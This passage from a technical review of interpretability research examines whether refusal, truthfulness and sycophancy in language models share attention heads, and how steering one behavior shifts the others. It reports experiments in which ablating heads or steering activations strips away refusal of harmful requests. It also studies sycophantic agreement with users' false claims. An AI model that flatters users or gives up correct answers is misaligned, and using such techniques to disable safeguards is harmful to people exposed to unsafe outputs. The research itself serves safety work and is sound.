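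The choice of prompts could also have increased the overlap. The refusal heads were identified using 157 StrongReject requests that the model had answered when steered toward truth. Refusal was most vulnerable to that steering on these requests, so using them may favor heads that respond to it. Both sets of prompts also asked the model to choose between options A and B, so heads that process the options or produce the letter could rank highly for both behaviors even if they have nothing to do with truth or safety.

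Removing the 20 shared heads while boosting heads that do not support refusal greatly increased the share of harmful requests that the model answered. This shows that refusal depends on the balance between these heads, but not that the shared heads cause the trade-off. One could test that by removing the same 20 heads, measuring truthfulness as well as refusal, and comparing the results with those from removing 20 refusal heads that are not on the hallucination list.

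Better evidence comes from the remedy, which relies on separating refusal from false answers within the shared heads. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on attention outputs and looked for features linked to refusal and to wrong answers. They discarded the features linked to both and used the remaining refusal features to define a subspace $S$. During fine-tuning they removed the part of each update $g$ that lay in this subspace:

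$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S\, g$$

where $\Pi_S$ projects onto $S$. The aim is to let the shared heads change in any way that leaves their refusal features alone.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions, with 10% harmful examples mixed in to make refusal harder to preserve. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe replies to 55.2% of AdvBench requests. Protecting the refusal subspace reduced this to 4.0%, but also lowered average accuracy on the commonsense and reasoning tests by about two points. When randomly chosen features were protected instead, the unsafe reply rate was 40.0%, so most of the reduction depended on which features were protected. On a multiple-choice measure of TruthfulQA, the protected model scored 37.8%, compared with 34.8% for the original model.

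So training can protect refusal and still slightly improve truthfulness. This suggests that the two behaviors are at least partly separable by direction, even where they share heads. But the researchers tested the remedy on fine-tuning, not on the steering that had caused the trade-off. It is unclear whether protecting the same features during steering would allow the much larger gains in accuracy seen at strengths 3 to 5.

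### How both studies can be right

The two teams selected heads in different ways, which may account for most of the conflict. Inference-Time Intervention steers the heads with the most accurate probes. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the heads selected for false premises overlapped with those selected for the other tasks by more than 30% when chosen by classification accuracy, but by only 4% when chosen by path patching. An intervention that picks heads by probe accuracy is therefore more likely to change heads that also matter for other behaviors, while picking them by path patching may largely avoid those heads.

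The scores also measure different effects. Xiao and colleagues held all other heads fixed, so their scores leave out any influence that passes through a later head. Mahmoud and colleagues let the rest of the model change when a head was removed, so their scores include it. Suppose an early head detects that a question is about drugs, and one later head uses this information to produce a refusal while another uses it to recall a fact. The early head could rank highly for both behaviors in Mahmoud and colleagues' study and for neither in Xiao and colleagues'.

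The trade-off also doesn't require any shared heads. The rank-one module writes into the residual stream from the MLPs, and every later head reads that stream, so the module could weaken heads used only for refusal by changing their inputs. This explanation fits the steering results as well as the shared-heads explanation does.

The results for harmful requests also conflict less than they appear to. After joint steering, Llama-2-13B-Chat corrected more false premises and still scored 98.3% for safety on AdvBench. But the steering also pushed the model to decline preference questions, which could have offset any loss of refusal from steering the false-premise heads. A cleaner test would steer only those heads and measure refusal of harmful requests.

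For now, the evidence supports the trade-off under strong steering better than the idea that refusal and false answers share heads. The evidence for separate heads is not strong either, because it relies on ten pairs of prompts and a list of false-premise heads that did no better than random heads.

### Refusal and sycophancy

Sycophancy and over-refusal share three heads in Llama-2-13B-Chat, which seems to be the only published head count relevant to whether sycophancy and refusal overlap. Research on directions suggests a closer connection. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy steering vectors point against the refusal direction, and that in five of six models a vector's alignment with that direction predicted how it changed the success of jailbreaks. But these vectors act on the residual stream, where different heads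 can write along the same direction, so the result doesn't show that sycophancy and refusal share heads.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, traced how such directions arise for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each direction, they looked for a circuit of earlier connections that builds it and a circuit of later ones that carries its effect to the output. They scored the connections with the newer of the two fast approximations that Hanna and colleagues compared, and called a circuit faithful if it recovered at least 85% of the effect by itself.

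For refusal, they computed the direction as Huang and colleagues did, at layer 15. After they removed the component along this direction, a connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 possible edges recovered 98.8% of it. To test behavior, they ablated a larger set, the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, which reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 93.8% to 20.3%. Ablating random sets of edges barely changed the model's preference for refusing.

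To check whether the refusal direction explained this loss, they restored only the component along that direction at layer 15, with the 3,000 edges still ablated. This brought back 94% of the lost preference for refusing at the end of the prompt. At least for this measure, most of what these edges contribute to refusal passes through one direction.

The sycophancy circuits were larger than the refusal circuit. The researchers asked the model the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic or not to be, and another language model scored its replies from 0 to 100. They extracted one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the average over the reply. The smallest connected circuit that faithfully built the prompt direction had 16,451 edges, about 24 times as many as the refusal circuit. For the reply direction, the largest circuit they tried had 14,656 edges and recovered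 only 77%.

The reply direction also accounted for less of the behavior. Replacing the model's complete state under the sycophantic instruction with its state under the opposite instruction removed 81% of the shift toward sycophantic answers. Replacing only the component along the reply direction removed 30%, so most of the instruction's effect passes through other parts of the state.

Yet steering along the reply direction lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and to 39.4 when only 2,998 later edges could transmit the steering. A small set of connections can therefore carry nearly all of this effect, even though the model's ordinary sycophancy depends on many more. Heads found by tracing the effect of steering may not be the heads that normally produce the behavior.

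Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu describe the attention parts of their graph only as "attention outputs", which could mean whole layers. The edge counts show that each part is a single head. Fifteen layers with 28 heads each, and separate query, key and value inputs for every head, give exactly 260,956 possible edges. With one attention component per layer, the graph would have fewer than 1,000.

The researchers could compare the heads in the two circuits, but they don't report any overlap. They also caution against comparing edge counts when the circuits have different targets. The refusal test removed a direction throughout the model, while the sycophancy test replaced a component with its value under the opposite instruction. The factor of 24 is therefore only a rough sign that sycophancy is more spread out.

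Counting shared heads might not help much here. The 15 layers before the measured direction contain 420 heads, so the prompt circuit for sycophancy has about 39 edges per head. It probably includes most of those heads, and would then overlap with almost any refusal circuit. But comparing only a short list of top heads would leave out much of what produces sycophancy. Earlier head studies also suggest that sycophancy is relatively spread out across heads, since the refusal effect that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama-2-7b-chat was more concentrated than the sycophancy effect that Chen and colleagues found in Llama-2-13B Chat.

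An informal experiment with sparse autoencoders in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provides weaker evidence that refusal and sycophancy are separate. In each layer, the strongest refusal features and the strongest sycophancy features did not overlap. The refusal features peaked around layer 11 and the sycophancy features around layer 18. But each layer had only a handful of features above the cutoff out of many thousands, so two random lists would almost never overlap either. The autoencoders also came from the base model, not the chat version. The "sycophancy" prompts included a claim that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer, which is closer to group pressure than to pleasing a user. Finally, the experiment examined features in the residual stream and not individual heads, so it doesn't show whether the same heads write both kinds of feature.

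## Do refusal, truthfulness or sycophancy reuse the heads for retrieval and in-context learning?

Some sycophancy heads could be ordinary induction or retrieval heads if copying explains part of sycophancy. For example, if a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and then asks for the capital, a model that answers "Sydney" may be deferring to the user or may be copying the nearest answer in the prompt. Refusal might overlap with in-context learning because a model has to recognize what kind of request it has received in order to refuse, and function-vector heads encode the kind of task that a prompt sets. A truthfulness head might be one that favors stored facts over claims in the prompt.

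The studies that identified refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy heads do not appear to have counted how many of those heads are also induction, function-vector or retrieval heads. The closest evidence comes from experiments that put a wrong answer in the prompt when the model could have answered correctly.

### Heads that copy wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labeled examples of a classification task, then a new item to label. The labels were either all correct or consistently swapped, so that every sports headline might be labeled "business". Across 14 datasets, GPT-J's average accuracy was 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with swapped ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model came to favor the swapped label over other wrong labels as the number of examples grew, so it was following the examples and not merely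 confused by them.

The researchers then read off the answer the model would give at each layer. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt until about layer 13, where accuracy on prompts with swapped labels began to fall. In Llama-2-7B, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 17. Zeroing all of GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16 raised its accuracy on swapped labels to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLPs in those layers raised it only to 38.0%.

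To find the individual heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored each head by where it attends from the new item $x$:

$$\mathrm{PM}(h) = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{same class}} A_h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{other class}} A_h(x, y_i)$$

Here $A_h(x, y_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the label of example $i$, and $L$ is the number of possible labels. A head scores highly if it attends to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new one. For example, when the new item is "beet", a high-scoring head attends to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic".

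They computed this score on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, and selected the top five of GPT-J's 448 heads. Zeroing those five reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by 39% on average across the 14 other datasets, while zeroing five random heads barely reduced it. Zeroing the selected heads lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3 percentage points. When only half of the examples had wrong labels, zeroing the selected heads reduced the gap by 15%.

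As expected, the selected heads also raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of heads, the difference was about zero.

Halawi and colleagues call these "false induction heads", but the score doesn't depend on the labels being false. A head that looks up the label of similar items would score just as highly if every label were correct. Such a head resembles the reader heads that Gao and Gao later found, which match items by meaning. Removing it may do little harm when the labels are correct simply because the model can already classify film reviews or headlines without copying. So these may be ordinary in-context-learning heads that make the model less accurate only when the examples are mislabelled.

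That is the best available reason to expect some overlap between in-context learning and truthfulness. It is less clear whether the overlap extends to sycophancy, because a user who states one wrong answer gives the model a single claim to copy, with no series of similar items to match. The results across layers also differ. Halawi and colleagues found that the right answer was easier to read in the middle layers than at the end, but Chen, Ying and colleagues found no layer of Llama-3.1-8B where the right answer clearly led before the user's wrong answer took over.

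Examples can also change an answer in ways other than copying. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* compares the swapped-label task with off-by-one addition and argues that in both, the model first works out an ordinary answer, then infers from the examples how to change it. Consistently swapped labels do follow a rule that a model could learn. But when Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", the early layers did no better than chance, so the pattern they found depends on what the labels mean.

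### Heads for the prompt and heads for memory

An experiment in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to sycophancy because each prompt contains a single false statement. For example, the researchers told the model that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it for the capital of France. They used only questions the model answered correctly without the false statement, so any switch to Rome came from the prompt.

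In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they found heads in the middle and late layers that push in opposite directions. "Memory heads" favor the stored answer, Paris, and "context heads" favor the answer in the prompt, Rome. To measure this by path patching, they replaced "Rome" in the prompt with a placeholder for an unknown word and transferred one head's resulting output into the original run:

$$S_c(h) = \big[P(\text{Rome}) - P(\text{Paris})\big] - \big[P_h(\text{Rome}) - P_h(\text{Paris})\big]$$

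$P_h$ is the probability after the transfer. A positive score means the head normally favors the prompt. A similar score measures how strongly each head favors memory. Jin and colleagues then zeroed the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use.

Removing heads strongly affected whether the model gave its stored answer or the one in the prompt. In Llama-2-7B, removing heads that worked against memory raised the share of stored answers from 46.3% to 98.1%. Removing heads that worked against the prompt raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 53.7% to 97.4%. Averaged over eight models, the two shares rose from about half to 93.7% and 88.8%, respectively. Heads chosen on capital cities also worked for other relations, such as official languages, where Llama-2-7B's share of stored answers rose from 18.8% to 73.7%.

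The results show that a model can have heads that favor one source over the other in this kind of conflict. They are weaker evidence that separate heads perform the two functions, because each head's score is the difference between its effects on the two answers. A head that raises the probability of Rome and Paris equally scores zero, even if it contributes a lot to both, so lists based on this score leave out the heads that would show an overlap.

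If sycophancy works the same way, context heads should appear among the sycophancy heads when a user states a wrong answer. Context heads are less likely to explain why a model changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?", since that question contains no alternative answer to copy. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that different heads are involved in these two situations.

Truthful answers can also come from copying. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with a country's true capital and another with a false one. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. When they blocked attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that the model was copying the true answer instead of recalling it from the country's name. So which heads produce a truthful answer may depend on whether the prompt contains it. In Inference-Time Intervention, Li and colleagues attached the answer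 to each question before probing the heads, so some of their truthfulness heads could be reading the answer from the input.

Sycophancy and in-context learning may share few heads. An edit by Shapira and colleagues reduced sycophancy without weakening the models' ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples, though it changed scattered weights rather than whole heads.

### Heads that change sides

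The division into memory heads and context heads did not hold when Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, varied how the prompt presented the false answer. They compared a single false sentence with a coherent paragraph that elaborated on it, for example by describing Beijing as the cultural heart of France. They ranked heads in Gemma-2b by how much zeroing each one raised the probability of the prompt's answer after a single sentence. The table shows what happened when they zeroed the top four.

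| Change in probability (heads given as layer-head) | Head 8-0 | Head 15-6 | Head 9-3 | Head 13-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence: prompt's answer | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Single sentence: stored answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Paragraph: prompt's answer | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Paragraph: stored answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Zeroing two of the four heads, 9-3 and 13-5, made the model rely more on the prompt with a single false sentence, but more on memory with a paragraph. Li, Chen and Tong call all four "context heads" in the single-sentence case, but by Jin and colleagues' definition they would be memory heads, because zeroing them made the model rely less on memory.

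Part of the reversal may occur because Gemma already gave the stored answer almost no probability after a paragraph (0.03 in a related test), so removing almost any useful component might make the prompt's answer less probable. Zeroing the attention or the MLP in nearly any layer did raise the probability of the stored answer after a paragraph, and lowered it when there was no conflict. A comparison with random heads would show whether heads 9-3 and 13-5 are unusual.

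Li, Chen and Tong retested Jin and colleagues' method, which removes heads to make models rely on memory rather than the prompt. They selected the heads using facts about capital cities and tested the models on six kinds of fact. In Gemma, removing the heads lowered average accuracy on plain questions with no false context from 78.1% to 61.2%, so some of them were evidently helping to recall facts as well as favoring the prompt. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy on plain questions fell only from 82.5% to 80.6%, so heads with both roles may matter less there, at least for these facts.

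Removing more heads didn't always raise the probability of the stored answer further. In tests on capital cities that included a misleading paragraph, zeroing the head whose removal helped most raised that probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and zeroing the top three raised it to 0.24. With ten heads zeroed, it was only 0.14, even though removing any one of the ten alone had raised it.

A small mathematical model explains how one head could hold both functions. It has two layers with one head each. The first head records which word came before each position. The second can use that record to copy a word from the prompt, as an induction head does, but it can also attend to the subject of the question and write a fact about it. If $a_{\text{copy}}$ and $a_{\text{fact}}$ measure how strongly it attends to each source, and $w_{\text{copy}}$ and $w_{\text{fact}}$ how strongly it writes each answer,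 then the prompt wins when

$$e^{a_{\text{copy}}}\, w_{\text{copy}} > e^{a_{\text{fact}}}\, w_{\text{fact}}$$

The exponentials come from the softmax that sets the attention weights. When the prompt conflicts with the model's memory and the model follows the prompt, both heads look like context heads, because copying requires both. But removing the first head stops the second from copying and leaves it as a pure memory head. Removing the second head as well deletes the fact the researcher wanted the model to use.

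The researchers proved that ordinary training can produce such a second head, but only in a simplified setting where the first layer already works perfectly. Real models have many heads in each layer and could divide the work differently. Still, the example shows why a head's listed role may hold only while the rest of the network is intact.

Some heads do keep the same role. Li, Chen and Tong selected heads that helped whether the prompt contained no conflict, a false sentence or a false paragraph. They saved those heads' outputs from one run and added scaled copies in a second run, so that changing one head would not alter the next head's input. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy after a false paragraph rose from 0.2% to 83.0%, while accuracy on plain questions stayed at about 82%.

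A list of sycophancy or truthfulness heads made from one type of prompt might include heads that have the opposite effect on another type. Counting the overlap with in-context-learning heads would therefore require scoring heads on several types of prompt and reporting which ones make the list each time.

### Does refusal depend on recognizing a task?

In-context learning can produce refusal in models without safety training. Zhou and colleagues gave two such base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, a prompt containing safety instructions and sample exchanges. The models answered at most 5% of the harmful requests in any test set, and close to none in nearly all of them. However, these shares come from the same keyword test as the team's other results.

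Zhou and colleagues left out system prompts when they searched for refusal heads. They wanted to find the heads behind the refusals that safety training produces, and worried that a system prompt would bring in heads for in-context learning. This choice would partly explain a low overlap between their list and a list of in-context-learning heads. Teams that search with a system prompt might find more overlap in the same model.

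They also tested whether the refusal heads mattered when the model had a system prompt. With its official prompt format, Llama-2-7b-chat answered none of the harmful requests, but it answered more than 30% after they flattened the attention of the refusal head. The system prompt said only "You are a helpful assistant", with no instruction to refuse, so this result doesn't show that one head supports both trained refusal and refusal learned from the prompt.

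A better test used a longer system prompt that told the model to avoid harmful content. In selected examples, the ablated model repeated part of the system prompt instead of refusing or answering the harmful request. Evidently it could still copy from the prompt but no longer applied the instruction. That would fit refusal and copying using separate heads, but a few chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

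Other results are more compatible with an overlap with retrieval. Shrinking the value matrices of the heads ranked highest across a whole set of requests had barely affected refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat. But when Zhou and colleagues chose the heads separately for each request, shrinking the value matrices of just three heads raised the share of harmful requests answered by 0.32 on one test set and 0.41 on another. So the heads whose output matters for refusal seem to vary from request to request.

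Some weak retrieval heads similarly respond only to certain phrases. A head that responds to the word "bomb" might contribute to refusing a request that contains it, but not one about tax fraud. However, choosing heads by how much they change the reply to one request also makes a large effect on that request more likely, whatever the heads do. A standard retrieval test would be a simple way to check whether they are retrieval heads.

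### Comparing published head numbers

Even without a published count, a reader could compare two lists by hand if both gave layer and head numbers for the same model. Llama-2-7B is the most promising candidate because Zhou and colleagues studied its chat version, Jin and colleagues studied the base model, and Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in it for induction and function vectors. The table lists the individual heads that several studies name in their text.

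| Function | Study | Model | Heads named (layer-head) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 2-26 |
| Correcting false premises and declining to give a preference | Xiao and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 18-27 |
| Favoring the prompt or memory | Jin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | None; heatmaps only |
| Favoring the prompt or memory | Li, Chen and Tong | Gemma-2b | 8-0, 9-3, 13-5, 15-6 |
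| Copying wrong labels | Halawi and colleagues | GPT-J | None |

No two rows name heads in the same model, so the number of coincidences is not zero but undefined.

Comparing a single refusal head with even a full list of retrieval heads could show very little. If the list held the top 5% of heads for retrieval, or 51 of 1,024, a randomly chosen head would be on it 5% of the time. Finding head 2-26 on the list would be mildly interesting, but its absence would be expected whether or not refusal and retrieval share other heads.

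The refusal head in layer 2 is also unlikely to match some lists because it comes so early in the model. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads mainly in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper. The heads that copy wrong labels generally appear around or after the layer where the two kinds of prompt diverge, which is layer 13 at the earliest in Llama-2-7B. The refusal heads that Huang and colleagues found in the middle and upper layers of the chat model are better candidates for overlap. For those heads, the chance level of overlap should be estimated by shuffling heads within layers.

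Differences in numbering can also cause errors. Li, Chen and Tong count from zero, since they list a head 8-0. Zhou and colleagues count layers and heads from one in their written search procedure, but software usually counts from zero, so their head 2-26 could be either the 26th head of the second layer or the 27th head of the third. Anyone comparing lists should check the released code before counting a match.

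Li, Chen and Tong cite the first generation of Gemma, whose 2-billion-parameter model has 18 layers, but they count 26 in their analysis, which fits the later Gemma-2-2B. If they used Gemma-2-2B, one could compare their four heads with the 15 sycophancy heads that Pandey selected in that model. Random lists of four and 15 heads would share about 0.3 heads on average, and would share two or more about 3% of the time. Two matches would therefore be worth following up, but finding none would be little evidence either way.

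Comparing a base model with its chat version is a smaller problem, because heads seem to largely keep their roles through fine-tuning, as suggested by Wu and colleagues' results for retrieval and Zhou and colleagues' results for refusal. A few changes near the cutoff would still matter when a list has only ten heads.

Longer lists of heads would make the comparison informative. Zhou and colleagues identified ten refusal heads in Llama-2-7b-chat but show their positions only in a diagram. Ten heads chosen at random would include about 0.5 of the 51 retrieval heads on average, and three or more about 1% of the time. Publishing all ten head numbers, along with every head's retrieval, induction and function-vector scores in the same chat model, would be enough to run this test. The scores would also show whether a refusal head missing from a top-5% list ranks just below the cutoff or near the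 bottom.

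## Does steering one behavior through its heads shift the others predictably?

Steering a model away from sycophancy may also make it refuse more or less often, depending on how the directions of the added vectors compare with the directions that matter for refusal. A list of shared heads does not include those directions, so it cannot be used to predict the change in refusals. A short calculation makes this precise and shows why overlap is more informative about ablation than about steering.

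### A first-order prediction

This report derives the prediction below using only the standard linear approximation from calculus. It does not appear in the studies discussed so far.

Let $m_B$ be a measure of behavior B, such as how much more probable a refusal is than a harmful answer, in log-probability. Let $o_h$ be the vector that head $h$ writes to the residual stream. The gradient $g_h = \partial m_B / \partial o_h$ gives the rate at which $m_B$ changes as $o_h$ moves in each direction. If an engineer adds $\alpha v_h$ to the output of every head in a set $A$, then for small $\alpha$

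$$\Delta m_B \approx \alpha \sum_{h \in A} \langle g_h, v_h \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an inner product. If the engineer steers at several tokens, the sum also runs over those tokens. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives every gradient for a prompt. The engineer can therefore average the prediction over many prompts before steering anything.

A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so adding a fixed vector to one head's output at a given token has exactly the same effect as adding it to another's. The choice of heads still matters because it limits which vectors the engineer can add. In many models, a head writes in only 64 or 128 dimensions.

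The formula does not include the list of heads for behavior B, so steering a head that no study has linked to refusal can still change refusal if the added vector points along refusal's gradient.

### Two shared heads with different side effects

In an invented example, two heads in different layers are on both the sycophancy list and the refusal list. Only two dimensions of the residual stream matter, and the gradient of the refusal measure is $(2, 0)$ at both heads. When a request is harmful, each head's output moves by $(1, 0)$, which adds about 2 to the refusal measure. Both heads therefore rank highly for refusal.

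The engineer steers both heads with $\alpha = 0.5$. Each row below is a different imaginary model, in which the vectors shown reduce sycophancy by the same amount.

| Vector for head 1 | Vector for head 2 | Predicted change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 × (2 + 2) = +2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 × (0 + 0) = 0 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 × (2 − 2) = 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 × (−2 − 2) = −2 |

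The shared fraction is 100% in every row, yet refusal can rise, fall or stay the same. In the third row, steering either head alone would change refusal by one point, but steering both would leave it unchanged because the two effects cancel.

### What overlap alone can predict

Overlap is more informative about ablation. Setting a head to zero adds $-o_h$ to the residual stream, so the predicted change is $-\langle g_h, o_h \rangle$. If researchers chose the refusal heads by ablating them, this change is large for every head on their list. Ablating the heads that refusal shares with sycophancy should then disturb refusal too, unless other components compensate.

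An unsigned list of heads still does not show which way a behavior will change. For example, zeroing the heads that sycophancy shares with true-or-false judgments made Gemma-2-2B agree with mistaken users more often but made Qwen3-8B do so less often.

For steering, a head's place on the refusal list implies only that refusal's gradient has a sizable component in the dimensions the head can write to. The size of that component limits how much a vector of a given length can change refusal as a side effect. A random vector in 64 dimensions would typically have one-eighth of the maximum effect ($1/\sqrt{64}$) and would be equally likely to raise or lower refusal. Steering vectors are not random, so their effects could be larger or smaller than that.

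Even that much does not hold for lists made by write norm or probe accuracy, since neither ranking uses the gradient.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The prediction assumes that the gradient stays the same as the activations move. Write $\delta$ for the combined change to all the steered heads, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyzes this error for patching, and the same expansion applies to steering:

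$$\Delta m_B = \langle g, \delta \rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

Doubling the steering strength doubles the first term but quadruples the second. Inference-Time Intervention shifted heads by 15 standard deviations, so the second term could easily matter there. When Mahmoud and colleagues steered toward truth, refusal barely changed at low strengths and then collapsed as the strength increased.

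Attribution patching uses the same approximation. It estimates the effects of activation patching quickly by multiplying each gradient by the change in activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these estimates with the real effects of patching and found a fairly weak relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which the paper interprets to mean that the estimates are about twice as large as the real effects. But with a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.27} = 0.52$, an ordinary regression line would have about the same slope even if the estimates and the real effects were equally spread out. The result is therefore better evidence that the errors are scattered than that the estimates are consistently twice too large.

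Some of the errors come from the softmax that sets attention weights. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change barely moves the weights, so the gradient is close to zero even though a larger change can redirect the head completely. *AtP* (2024) therefore recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the model.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that an attention weight $a$ close to zero becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/a)$, which is about 7 for a weight of 0.001. A steering vector could therefore seem harmless at low strength, then suddenly make later heads attend to a different part of the prompt as its strength increases.

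Steering several layers at once adds another error. A vector added in layer 12 changes what the heads in layer 18 receive, so the gradient at layer 18 no longer matches the one the engineer calculated. During a long reply, the model also reads the tokens it wrote while steered, so a small early change in wording can alter the rest of the answer.

### Self-repair

Other components may also compensate when a head changes, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that after one attention layer was ablated, another often partly compensated. Late MLPs also normally suppressed the most likely next token. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which might be expected to teach a network to compensate.

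Self-repair also occurs when a single head is ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect of ablating each head in the small model Pythia-1B, using the 2% of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers, the parts of the model after the head compensated for its loss, but not completely, so the output still changed by a small, noticeable amount.

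*Copy Suppression* (2023) examined how GPT-2 Small compensates for ablated heads. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name into the answer when the model identifies an indirect object. After researchers ablated all three, two later heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Those two heads normally suppress the name that the others copy, so they had less to suppress once the copying stopped.

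A gradient calculated through the whole model includes the compensation that a very small step would trigger. The version of path patching Chen and colleagues used leaves compensation out because it holds later components fixed, so its scores could overstate how much a behavior changes when an engineer steers or ablates a head in a working model. The effects of large steps and complete ablations are harder to predict with either method, because they can trigger compensation that a small step would not.

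McGrath and colleagues also found that ablating one layer affected only a small number of later layers. Interactions between distant layers may therefore often be modest, which would make effects easier to predict.

### Side effects in a broad benchmark

Most measurements of side effects come from steering whole layers. They are still relevant to heads, because adding a fixed vector to a head is the same as adding it to the residual stream at that point. Sparse Activation Control, the closest head-level test described so far, improved three tasks at once with moderate interference between them.

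*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Three methods add a vector to the residual stream, and two remove or reset the component along a direction. None selects individual heads. The study used each method to suppress refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias, then measured the effects on other behaviors, using 18 datasets in all.

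They summarized the side effects on a group of $n$ tests by the root-mean-square change in score:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} \big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

Squaring the changes removes their signs, so they also calculated how much of the squared total came from scores that got worse. The table shows the most relevant results.

| Intervention | Behaviors measured | Change (points) | Share from worse scores |
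|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress refusal | Social behaviors, including sycophancy | 12.9 | 99% |
| Suppress refusal | Epistemic integrity, including TruthfulQA | 6.6 | 30% |
| Suppress refusal | Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% |
| Reduce hallucination | Refusal | 0.8 | 70% |
| Reduce hallucination | Social behaviors, including sycophancy | 4.2 | 62% |
| Reduce hallucination | Epistemic integrity, including TruthfulQA | 3.1 | 61% |

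The most consistent side effect of suppressing refusal was worse social behavior, including more sycophancy. Social behaviors were also the most sensitive to refusal steering in two smaller Qwen models. This fits the finding by Li, Fastowski and colleagues that sycophancy vectors point against the refusal direction.

The sycophancy test had only 110 prompts, and a language model judged whether each reply reinforced the user's existing views. Reinforcing those views is a broader behavior than giving up a correct answer. Siu and colleagues advise treating results from this test as trends rather than precise measurements.

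Suppressing refusal more often improved epistemic integrity than harmed it. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they steered toward truth, which weakened refusal. But the epistemic integrity figure combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model distorts a user's opinion when rephrasing it, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that TruthfulQA scores improved.

The refusal figures probably understate how much successfully suppressing refusal shifts other behaviors, because they cover all five methods, three of which barely suppressed it. On validation prompts, those three got the models to answer at most 7% of harmful requests, while the other two reached 54% to 80%. The small effect of hallucination steering on refusal is weak evidence that hallucination and refusal are separate, because the steering often failed to reduce hallucination.

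Other effects varied by model and method. Suppressing refusal severely worsened explicit bias and moral judgment in Llama but had little effect on them in Qwen. Hallucination steering moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Llama, two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination had opposite effects on another kind. The first-order formula would lead us to expect this, since two vectors can both reduce the intended behavior and still have different components along another behavior's gradient.

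Side effects also grew with stronger interventions. In the main experiments, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination often worked better, but side effects often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the intended kind reduced side effects, but Llama still became more likely to answer harmful requests when steered this way against one kind of hallucination.

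### Steering kinds of sycophancy separately

The benchmark measures sycophancy but does not steer it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) steered three related behaviors: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. It used only arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim.

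Each behavior's direction was the difference between average residual-stream activations. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

The table shows how much each behavior changed when steered, averaged over layers, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviors in parentheses. All figures are percentage points.

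| Model | False agreement | True agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

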